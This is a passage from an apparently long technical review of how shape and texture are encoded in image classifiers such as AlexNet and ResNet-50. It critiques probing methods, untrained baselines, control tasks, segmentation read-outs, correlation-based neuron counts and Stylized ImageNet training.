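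Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. On the Trifeature pictures, networks trained on one feature resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different feature. Training evidently leaves much of the initial structure in place.

### When two features predict the same label

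Shape and texture usually indicate the same class in photographs, so a network could learn to classify many photographs by either cue. Hermann and Lampinen imitated this with Trifeature pictures in which each shape always appeared in the same colour, or always in the same texture. They probed the trained networks with pictures in which the features varied independently, so that a probe could not use one feature as a substitute for the other.

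After training, one of the two features was always much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture, which matches the order before training. The less decodable feature sometimes fell below its untrained level, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in pool3 and fc6 when it was paired with colour, and to texture in pool3 when it was paired with shape.

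The link was then weakened, so that one feature still predicted the label perfectly and the other agreed with it only some of the time. Training suppressed the less reliable feature by about the same amount at most levels of agreement. It slightly enhanced that feature only when the two agreed in 90% of pictures.

A network can also favour an easy feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen showed this by training small fully connected networks on strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer can extract the easy feature. The hard feature required an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1 and which no weighted sum of the digits can compute. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label 80% of the time and the hard feature agreed with it 90% of the time.

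As the easy feature became more predictive, the hard one became difficult to decode. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better than a linear one, which suggests that the network hadn't just encoded the hard feature nonlinearly. Individual input digits remained about 80% decodable, so the network kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature but didn't compute it.

On the Trifeature pictures, shape is easier than texture to decode from an untrained network, and training favours shape. These results suggest an explanation for texture bias on ImageNet. If both features predict the labels, training should favour the one that is easier to decode from the untrained network. This explains texture bias only if texture is easier than shape to decode in natural images.

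Shape may be harder to decode relative to texture in natural images than in Trifeature images. A Trifeature triangle has one outline, while cats curl up, stretch and turn away from the camera, and random crops often cut off part of the outline. Natural textures also come with colours, such as the grey of elephant skin, and colour was the easiest feature to decode. However, when Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on GST images, both learned shape more accurately than texture, although the data split favoured shape. Probing untrained networks on the GST images would be a more direct test.

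ImageNet also differs from the experiment because shape and texture may not be equally reliable cues to the label. Hermann and colleagues point to its many dog breeds, which have similar shapes, so a network would have to distinguish them by texture. For such categories, a network could favour texture because it predicts the label better, regardless of which cue was easier to decode before training.

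### The fall through AlexNet's last layers

Hermann and colleagues interpreted the drop in shape decodability after AlexNet's pool3 as a sign that the later layers remove shape information. But in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, every feature became harder to decode through the same layers. A random fully connected layer mixes all its inputs, and its ReLU sets negative results to zero, so some loss is expected. The drop in the ImageNet-trained network may therefore have occurred because training did little to preserve shape, rather than because the network learned to remove it.

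Unlike shape decodability, texture decodability rises through the fully connected layers of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet. If random layers make GST textures less decodable, as they do artificial textures, training must have reversed this effect for texture. The contrast between shape and texture would then be good evidence of learning, but the fall in shape decodability alone is not.

The size of the untrained fall doesn't carry over, however. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed fc6 and fc7 from 4,096 units to 95 for the Navon figures and to 29 for Trifeature, in proportion to the smaller number of classes. Going from the 9,216 numbers of pool3 to 29 is a reduction by a factor of more than 300, compared with 2.25 in the full network. Shape might fall much less in an untrained AlexNet of normal width, and Hermann and Lampinen themselves leave the effect of width as an open question. (Narrow layers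 don't make a loss inevitable, since the target feature stayed highly decodable in the same narrow layers after training.)

For ResNet-50, the small drop at the global average pool also occurs in the untrained network, as the arithmetic of averaging would suggest.

### More features than images

An untrained baseline is only one of the controls that a probe needs. With enough features, a linear probe can fit its training images perfectly whatever their labels are. For AlexNet's pool3, let H be the matrix with one row for each of the 716 GST training images and one column for each of the 9,216 features. If the rows are linearly independent, as is likely with so many more columns than rows, then for any table Y of target scores there is a weight matrix W that satisfies

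H Wᵀ = Y

The probe reaches 100% training accuracy whether the labels Y are the correct shape categories or random ones, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the network's features encode shape. The same is true of the other layers Hermann and colleagues probed, the smallest of which has 2,048 features.

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), linear classifiers on d features have a VC dimension of d + 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. For pool3, it is 9,217 points.

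Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that whole convolutional networks also easily fit random labels on their training images. Alain and Bengio cite this as a warning, because we would learn nothing about the network from a probe that merely fit its training data this way. They suggest giving the probe fewer features, such as a fixed random subset or one pooled value per feature map. However many features the probe has, only its accuracy on held-out images can count as evidence.

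### Random labels

Even held-out accuracy can mislead if the held-out items share something recognisable with the training items. Language researchers met this problem early, because the same words occur in both sets. A probe that predicts parts of speech might learn that "cat" is a noun by identifying the word, without using grammatical information in the representation.

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. The second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

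On the first layer of ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, their results were:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task, so the extra capacity is used almost entirely for memorising. The linear probe also memorises a good deal.

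Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one ranks higher. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which would raise the probe's accuracy there even if that layer doesn't encode grammar any better.

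The GST probes have the same problem, because about three quarters of the held-out images appear to reuse an object picture from the training set. A control task would assign each of the 160 object pictures a random category and keep that category the same across textures. A probe that only recognised known pictures would be expected to score about 77% on this task. If a pool3 probe came close to that score, AlexNet's 77.9% on the real shape categories would be weak evidence that the probe uses anything general about cats or cars. A much lower control score would mean that the real probe gained from what pictures in the same category have in common.

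*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence but always has the same tag in the control task. This objection is weaker for GST images, because each object picture also has exactly one shape category in the real task. Control tasks are still in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for judging a probe.

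A probe with high selectivity still needs an untrained baseline, because a network with random weights can also preserve general properties of its input. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an example from a network that generates molecules. Its controls indicated that the probes weren't memorising. Yet on the same 32,054 molecules, probes on an untrained copy of the network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 for the untrained network and 0.586 for the trained one.

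### What the shape studies checked

Hermann and colleagues measured held-out accuracy for the GST probes but reported neither an untrained baseline nor a control task. Their comparison with BagNet-17 is not a substitute for either, because it tested whether networks trained from scratch could classify the images by local details.

Hermann and Lampinen ran the untrained baseline but no control task. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained read-out modules to recover object outlines and also compared trained networks with random ones. Park and colleagues included two random networks in their study of textured digits, but the averages described above combine them with the trained ones.

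The missing baseline matters a lot for the GST results. A probe on an untrained AlexNet identified more than 60% of Navon letters from 23 possibilities, even though the letters changed position and angle. GST objects stay in the same place whatever their texture, which should make a known picture easier to recognise. But a strong natural texture makes their contours harder to find, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. Still, a probe on an untrained AlexNet could plausibly decode GST shape far above the chance level of 6.25%, and no published result rules out a score close to the trained network's.

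More recent probing work often includes such checks. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), which decodes viewing direction from frozen vision models, reports controls with shuffled labels and with random noise. It also applies the probe to the network's input. For the image generator PixArt-α, the average error was 17.8 degrees at the input and 5.9 degrees at an intermediate layer, so the direction was much easier to decode from that layer than from the input.

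### Information for a limited reader

It may seem contradictory that a layer can't add information about a picture but can raise a probe's accuracy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve this by defining information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y, given features X, is the lowest average error that any predictor f in V can achieve:

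H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information, which no computation can increase, but computation can increase it when V is smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in its plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it.

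For a shape probe, V is the set of linear classifiers. The 16 GST categories are equally common, so the uncertainty about shape without the features is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the best linear classifier leaves an average of 1 bit of uncertainty, the layer holds 3 bits of linearly usable information about shape. Random layers can also increase usable information, as in the handwritten digits example, so an increase is not by itself evidence of learning.

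The definition also clarifies the dispute over whether AlexNet's last layers "remove" shape. A fall in decodability is a fall in usable information, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information can be low while total information is high, if the encoding is very nonlinear. Limiting the size of the weights in V can also lower usable information without lowering total information, as in the earlier case of a layer that only shrinks a feature.

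### Unequal shares of the representation

A probe's accuracy in decoding a feature does not measure how much of the layer's activity the feature accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several independent features at once, with a separate output for each, so the features had equal roles in the output. In most experiments, the networks learned all of them almost perfectly.

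To measure a feature's share, they reversed the direction of a probe and predicted the activations from the feature. If φ is the vector of activations with its mean subtracted, f the feature and W_f the best linear predictor, the share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − E‖W_f f − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which a small fully connected network output an easy feature (the value of one input digit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other digits is odd). Both outputs were correct on all the test data, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%.

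Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many different ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

A feature that accounts for little of the variance is easy to miss. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. The nearest-neighbour comparisons of the GST images can also miss such features.

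In image networks, it is hard to predict which feature gets the larger share. When networks were trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour had by far the largest share at the last pooling layer of ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, shape did, although they learned shape most slowly. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the networks three objects at once, with tasks involving two-way classifications and comparisons, colour and texture had larger shares than shape in both kinds of network. So the strong grouping by texture in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is not a fixed property of the architecture.

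*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a simulation in which variables were as linearly decodable from a random layer of 1,024 units as from a trained one, but accounted linearly for only about a fifth of the random layer's variance. Measuring this share as well as decodability could reveal learning that a probe's accuracy does not show.

In extreme cases, a system can compute with a feature that no simple probe can decode. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A linear probe on the encrypted values would fail to recover the original numbers, even though every step of the calculation depends on them. Nothing suggests that image classifiers work this way, but the example shows that a failed probe alone isn't enough to conclude that a network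 doesn't use a feature.

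## Recovering object outlines from ImageNet features

A shape probe makes one prediction per picture, so its accuracy doesn't show how much of an object's outline a network's features preserve. Islam and colleagues tried to measure this pixel by pixel. They defined shape as an object's silhouette, the region it covers in the picture, regardless of its category. This is narrower than Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which included contours inside the silhouette. Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of a layer's neurons respond to shape and how many to texture.

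### Read-out modules

Islam and colleagues froze ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers and trained small read-out modules on their last features to label every position in a picture. Each module had one or three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. The training data came from PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which people have marked the pixels of each object. The modules predicted either a binary mask, which separates objects from background, or a semantic mask, which also assigns each object pixel to one of 20 categories.

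The one-layer module is linear. Its score for label k at position p is

score_k(p) = b_k + Σ_c Σ_d w_kcd h_c(p + d)

where h_c is feature map c and d runs over the nine positions of the 3 × 3 window. This is a linear probe that uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. Three layers with the usual ReLUs between them are not linear, and they also take in a wider window of 7 × 7 positions. Either difference could explain why the three-layer modules score higher.

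The scores are mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), which *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) calls the standard metric for this task. For each label, it compares the predicted region with the true one:

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

If an object covers 100 pixels and the module marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages over all labels, including background, so even a mask that marks no objects can score above zero. If background fills three quarters of the pixels, a module that labels everything as background has an IoU of 75% for background and 0% for objects, which gives a binary mIoU of 37.5%. With 21 labels, the same mask would score 3.6%.

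For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Network | One layer, binary | One layer, semantic | Three layers, binary | Three layers, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 48.0 | 6.1 | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-trained, frozen | 70.6 | 50.9 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained together with the module | 80.2 | 62.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

Unlike the GST probes, this experiment has an untrained baseline. ImageNet training adds about 22 points to the binary scores with either kind of module, and the rest of the 70.6 or 79.8 can be obtained with random weights. The untrained network's semantic scores are close to the floor, so nearly all of the 50.9 and 61.6 reflects learning.

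The bottom row shows the performance of the same architecture when its own weights are also trained for segmentation. With a three-layer read-out, the frozen ImageNet features come within 2.4 points of it on binary masks, closing 90% of the gap between random weights and full training. A one-layer read-out closes 70%. The features locate the object this well even though ImageNet training requires only a correct label for the whole image. Much of the object's location is linearly decodable, and the slightly larger read-out recovers most of the rest.

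Depth makes little difference. From ResNet-34 to ResNet-101, the three-layer binary score rises from 78.9 to 80.4 after ImageNet training.

A module could score near 80 without recovering an accurate outline, missing an animal's ears and tail, for example. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) reports that the true masks of PASCAL photographs still reach a mean IoU of 86.1 after being shrunk 32-fold and enlarged again. Masks coarsened 128-fold reach 50.9. These figures are for semantic masks, so they don't carry over exactly to binary ones, but they show that mean IoU depends mostly on whether a region of about the right size is in the right place.

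A module can also produce a good mask without a representation of shape. If the features at each position indicate fur or grass, the module can label fur as object and grass as background. The fur positions together will form the silhouette of a cat, even if neither the network nor the module represents that silhouette as a whole.

When Islam and colleagues repainted the test photographs in other textures, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored only 45.7 on binary masks and 8.5 on semantic ones. The modules that predicted the masks had been trained on ordinary photographs, where texture helps to find the object, so they hadn't learned to ignore it. The low scores therefore don't show that the outline is missing from the features. Park and colleagues' digit probes failed in a similar way when texture had been a reliable cue in their training pictures.

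### Outlines at each stage

Islam and colleagues also trained one-layer modules on the other stages of ResNet-50. Stage 1 is conv1, and stages 2 to 5 are conv2_x to conv5_x.

| Features | Binary | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 66.0 | 16.6 |
| Stages 2 to 4 | 74.5 | 42.2 |
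| Stages 2 to 5 | 77.3 | 53.7 |
| Stages 1 to 5 | 77.3 | 52.9 |

Binary scores stop rising at stage 4, while semantic scores gain another 17 points at stage 5. The last stage therefore makes an object's class easier to decode, but not its location.

Islam and colleagues found the amount of shape information in the first three stages surprising, but it is less surprising when compared with the results for an untrained network. A one-layer module on the last stage of a ResNet-50 with random weights scores 48.0, which is higher than stage 1 of the trained network and only 4.7 points lower than stage 2. Stage 3 is the first to beat the untrained network by a wide margin. ResNet-101 shows the same pattern, with 42.3 for stage 1 of the trained network and 44.9 for the untrained network.

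The comparison is rough, because a module on stage 1 bases its output at each position on a patch less than 20 pixels wide, while the last stage covers far more of the picture. Random weights at the same stage would be a better baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. Still, the patch size is itself a reason for doubt, because a patch that small can't contain the silhouette of a typical object, so the stage 1 module must rely on local colours and edges.

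Combining stages 2 to 5 raises the binary score from 70.6 to 77.3, nearly the score that the three-layer module achieves on stage 5 alone. Islam and colleagues concluded that the early stages encode some shape information that the late ones don't capture. This information may well be the exact position of the object's edges, since stage 2's grid is eight times finer than stage 5's. The combination raises the semantic score by only 2.8 points, as expected if the early stages contribute information about edges rather than categories.

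### How early in training outlines become decodable

To find out when this information appears, Islam and colleagues saved a ResNet-50 every five epochs of its ImageNet training (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and trained new modules on each copy. After 10 of 90 epochs, the binary score was 77.1, or 97.1% of its final value of 79.4. The semantic score was 52.9, or 88.2% of its final value of 60.0. They took this to mean that the network learns most shape information in the first few epochs and some of the category information later, after the learning rate drops.

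The percentages count from zero, however, and an untrained network doesn't start there. The final scores are close to those of the three-layer modules, for which random weights give 58.0 and 6.0. Measured from those starting points, the network had made

(77.1 − 58.0) / (79.4 − 58.0) = 89%

of its binary improvement by epoch 10, and

(52.9 − 6.0) / (60.0 − 6.0) = 87%

of its semantic improvement. Most of the learning does happen early, but there is little sign that outlines come before categories.

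### Counting shape and texture neurons

The second method needs no read-out. It uses pairs of pictures that share either their shape or their texture. Islam and colleagues took the PASCAL photographs that contain a single object and used style transfer to repaint each one in five textures. Two versions of the same photograph make a shape pair. Two photographs of different categories in the same texture make a texture pair. (In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" here means a whole feature map, so the last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons.)

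If a neuron responds only to shape, its activations for the two pictures of a shape pair should be about equal. For each neuron, the method computes the correlation ρ between the two activations over many pairs. Correlation is a stand-in for mutual information (MI), the amount that one activation reveals about the other:

MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is −½ ln 0.75 = 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits. For ρ = 0.9, it is −½ ln 0.19 = 0.83 nats, or 1.20 bits. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore increases the guaranteed information almost sixfold.

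The bound comes from Foster and Grassberger (2010), *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, and holds only if each activation follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They show that otherwise the information can be close to zero even when the correlation is close to 1. For example, a neuron might respond to only one photograph in a hundred, always with the same strength, whatever the texture. Its correlation across shape pairs is 1, but the two activations share only 0.08 bits because the neuron is almost always inactive. Foster and Grassberger consider such cases unlikely unless there are outliers. However, the Gaussian assumption is doubtful here because a neuron after a ReLU can output zero for many pictures.

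The neuron counts don't depend on the bound, because the method computes them from the correlations themselves. The procedure comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Average the correlations over all neurons, once for shape pairs and once for texture pairs, and call the results r_shape and r_texture. A third, "residual" factor stands for everything else and has a fixed score of 1. A softmax then divides the layer's N neurons among the three:

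N_shape = N · exp(r_shape) / (exp(r_shape) + exp(r_texture) + exp(1))

(Islam and colleagues describe the scores as sums rather than averages. With sums in the thousands, the softmax would give nearly every neuron to the residual, so the published counts must come from averages.)

They report 349 shape neurons, 692 texture neurons and, by subtraction, 1,007 residual neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50. Deeper networks have slightly more shape neurons, with 365 in ResNet-101 and 371 in ResNet-152.

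### What a count of 349 means

The method divides the total number of neurons in proportion to the three exponentials and doesn't classify any individual neuron, so 349 is not a count of neurons that respond to shape. Solving the formula backwards for ResNet-50 gives an r_texture of about 0.62 and an r_shape of about −0.06, so the 17% of neurons attributed to shape corresponds to a slightly negative correlation.

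The correlation can be negative because a shape pair always combines two different textures out of five. Take a neuron that responds only to texture. If the first picture has a texture it responds to strongly, the second has one of the other four, to which it responds less on average. Its correlation across shape pairs is therefore −1/4. In a layer made up entirely of such neurons, the shape share would be

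exp(−0.25) / (exp(−0.25) + 2 · exp(1)) = 12.5%

or about 257 neurons out of 2,048, although not one of them responds to shape.

The published counts support this. BagNet-9, which works like BagNet-17 but with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, still has 276 shape neurons. Islam and colleagues compared it with ResNet-50 to check their method and found, as expected, that ResNet-50 has more shape neurons and fewer texture neurons. But the comparison also suggests that only about 70 of ResNet-50's 349 shape neurons, the excess over BagNet-9's count, are evidence that it encodes shape.

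In ResNet-50's first stage, the shape share is exactly 12.5%. It rises to 14.1%, 14.6%, 15.3% and 17.0% over the next four stages, while the texture share falls from 42.2% to 33.8%. Islam and colleagues cite the shares of the first two stages as further evidence that early layers encode shape, but a layer without any shape information would also get 12.5%, and 14.1% is only slightly higher. The rise towards the last stage is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which share corresponds to no shape information.

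If the effects of shape and texture on a neuron simply add up, the correlations can also be used to estimate how much of the variance in its activity each explains. In the last stage of ResNet-50, texture would explain about 62% of an average neuron's variance and shape about 10%. This agrees with the nearest-neighbour results, in which the same architecture grouped GST images mostly by texture.

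### AlexNet layer by layer

Islam and colleagues applied the method to every layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet:

| Layer | Shape neurons | Texture neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| pool1 | 19.0% | 31.7% |
| conv2 | 20.7% | 27.2% |
| pool2 | 20.7% | 26.1% |
| conv3 | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| conv4 | 21.2% | 25.8% |
| conv5 | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| pool3 | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| fc6 | 18.8% | 28.7% |
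| fc7 | 18.0% | 30.6% |

In the fully connected layers, the shape share falls and the texture share rises, and the linear probes of Hermann and colleagues show the same trends. With both methods, AlexNet's last convolutional features also favour texture less than ResNet-50's do.

The agreement on texture supports the finding because the two experiments used different pictures and different measures. The fall in the shape share adds less support. When texture explains more of the activity, the softmax assigns a smaller share to shape, and correlations across shape pairs also fall because those pairs differ in texture. If shape's own contribution stayed the same from pool3 to fc7 while texture's grew as observed, the shape share would still drop from 21.7% to about 18.8% under the additive assumption, which accounts for most of the drop to the published 18.0%.

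The two methods give conflicting results in the convolutional layers. Texture becomes easier to decode from layer to layer, but the share of texture neurons falls from 35.0% to 23.8%. This is probably because the probe has to recognise a category such as elephant skin, while the neuron count measures only whether activity changes when one of five fixed textures replaces another. Activity changes a great deal in conv1, whose filters respond to colours and edges.

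### Information spread over many neurons

A linear probe can also find shape where the neuron count finds hardly any, because the probe combines neurons and the count takes them one at a time. Suppose that s depends only on shape and t only on texture, that they vary independently, and that t has nine times the variance of s. Let two neurons compute

a = s + t and b = s − t

Shape explains a tenth of the variance in a and in b, so the count would include both as texture neurons. But (a + b) / 2 is exactly s, so a linear probe would recover s perfectly. ResNet-50 could be similar, since shape explains only about a tenth of the average neuron's variance, yet a shape probe on GST scores 66.2%.

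Esser and colleagues describe concepts in hidden layers as patterns over many neurons and say that one can't attribute a meaning to a single neuron. They used the softmax only to estimate how many dimensions to set aside for each concept, then trained a second, invertible network to collect each concept in its own dimensions. Islam and colleagues used the softmax estimate without the invertible network.

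Averaging the correlations also hides differences between neurons. A layer in which every neuron responds a little to both cues can get the same counts as one with separate groups of specialists. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, adapted the method to video. It compared what a network encodes about single frames with what it encodes about change over time. In addition to the softmax, it used a rule that sorts each unit by whether its correlation exceeds 0.5 for one factor, both or neither. The rule identifies units that encode both factors, but it would misclassify neurons a and b.

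Combining units also made the learned maps of Saha and colleagues much more selective. In Swin-Base, selectivity for style was 1.1 when a map could only sort the units and 16.1 when it could mix and stretch them.

The counts also use a broad definition of shape. The two images in a shape pair are versions of the same photograph, so they share its background and composition as well as the object's silhouette. A neuron that responds to a beach behind the object would therefore count towards shape.

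### Neuron counts during training and across architectures

Islam and colleagues found that the shape share in ResNet-50's last stage grows during ImageNet training while the texture share shrinks. In stage 4, the shape share hardly changes. Networks do not generally shift from texture to shape as they train.

Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, tracked the same counts in a ResNet-18 that began with ImageNet weights and then trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They replaced a fifth of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the test error fall, rise and fall again. The share of shape neurons did the same. Its correlation with the error was 0.90 up to epoch 12 and 0.77 from there to epoch 41, so the network tended to have more shape neurons when it made more mistakes. After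 that the correlation disappeared. The correlation also varied with the dataset and the proportion of wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it was only 0.13 over the first two phases, and with 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong it was −0.56.

Comparisons between fully trained networks are more consistent. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, counted shape and texture neurons in the penultimate layer of 624 ImageNet-trained models, including many vision transformers. Shape neurons made up about 35% to 55% of the two types combined, depending on the model. This share correlated with the models' shape bias on the GST images (r = 0.66) and with their ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.57). The counts therefore predict something about a network's decisions, even though they come from different images and exclude the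 final layer.

Shape bias also rose with accuracy (r = 0.45). The most accurate of the 624 models, a large EfficientNet, had the highest shape bias, at over 60%, without any training aimed at shape. But the relationship varied by model family. Oliveira and colleagues found that shape bias correlated strongly with accuracy among ResNeXt models (0.78) but not significantly among the original vision transformers.

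They also found that models with more shape neurons have fewer texture neurons, about one for one (r = −0.91), and inferred that the two kinds of feature compete. The method produces some of this trade-off, because the shares must add up to 100%. But if only the texture score varied between models, the softmax would add roughly 0.3 points to the shape share for each point that texture lost, compared with the observed figure of about one point. Allowing for the negative correlations that texture causes in shape pairs raises the 0.3 to only about half a point. So models with less texture-driven activity do seem to have more shape-driven activity.

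Oliveira and colleagues also suggest that more accurate models discard texture information in favour of shape. The counts can't establish that, because a cue can still be decodable after its share of a layer's activity shrinks.

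## What training on stylized images changes inside the network

The 624 models that Oliveira and colleagues compared differed in many ways besides shape bias. Stylized ImageNet (SIN) allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can train the same architecture once on ImageNet and once on SIN, then look for differences inside the two networks.

### Making Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the picture's label. The iterative algorithm of Gatys and colleagues would have taken far too long for more than a million pictures, so they used a faster method called AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation). A trained network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps. AdaIN then shifts and rescales each map x of the photograph so that it has the mean μ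 and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map y of the painting:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

A second network turns the result back into a picture. Means and standard deviations don't depend on position, so the picture takes its colours and brushwork from the painting and its layout from the photograph. Another advantage of this method is that a SIN network isn't trained on the kind of style transfer used in the test, because the cue-conflict images come from the slower algorithm.

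In SIN, the painting style of an image is unrelated to the object it shows, so a network can't reduce its training error much by learning textures. It has to rely on what the repainting preserves, mostly contours and their arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which only combine evidence from small patches. The table shows each network's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label was among its five highest-ranked labels) when it was trained and tested on the same image set.

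| Network | Largest patch | ImageNet | SIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Networks limited to smaller patches lose more accuracy on SIN. But even BagNet-9's accuracy of 10.0% is twenty times chance, and BagNet-33 classifies nearly half the images correctly. SIN therefore greatly weakens local cues but doesn't remove them all.

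### From texture to shape decisions

Training on SIN raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22.1% to 81% and VGG-16's from 17.2% to 77.4%. AlexNet reached 75.5% after training on SIN in PyTorch, but its 42.9% baseline came from a Caffe version. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports 26.4% for an ordinary AlexNet in PyTorch, so the rise is closer to 50 points than to 33.

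Familiarity with stylized pictures can't fully explain why the SIN-trained ResNet-50 chooses the shape category more often than the ImageNet-trained one. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023) fairly object in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts* that the cue-conflict test favours networks trained on style-transfer images. But Geirhos and colleagues also ran a version without style transfer, in which they filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another, and the SIN-trained network again chose shape more often.

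Features learned on SIN also transfer better than features learned on ImageNet. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on SIN. The SIN-trained one reached 82.6% on ImageNet without further training, better than its 79.0% on SIN itself. This asymmetry makes sense if the SIN network relies on contours, which both image sets contain, and the ImageNet network relies on natural textures, which only ImageNet contains.

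However, Geirhos and colleagues started all their SIN networks from ImageNet weights, because this gave better results than starting from scratch. The SIN network had already been trained on ordinary photographs, while the ImageNet network had not been trained on stylized ones. Sixty epochs on SIN, starting at a high learning rate, probably overwrote much of the earlier learning, but the 82.6% figure still doesn't show what a network would learn from SIN alone.

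The SIN network is also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its top prediction is correct for 60.2% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found a similar trade-off among 48 ResNet-50s trained with different methods. Those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ImageNet and similar test sets. Oliveira and colleagues had found the opposite correlation, but they compared many architectures, and a better architecture could raise both shape bias and accuracy.

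### Shape and texture neurons after SIN training

Islam and colleagues applied their neuron counts to ResNet-50s trained on each image set. The counts are shares of a layer's neurons, computed from average correlations between pictures with the same shape or texture.

| Stage | Shape, ImageNet | Shape, SIN | Texture, ImageNet | Texture, SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
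| 2 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 23.3% |

Almost all of the change is in the last two stages, and most of it is in the last one, where the number of shape neurons rises from 349 to 536 out of 2,048 and the number of texture neurons falls from 692 to 477.

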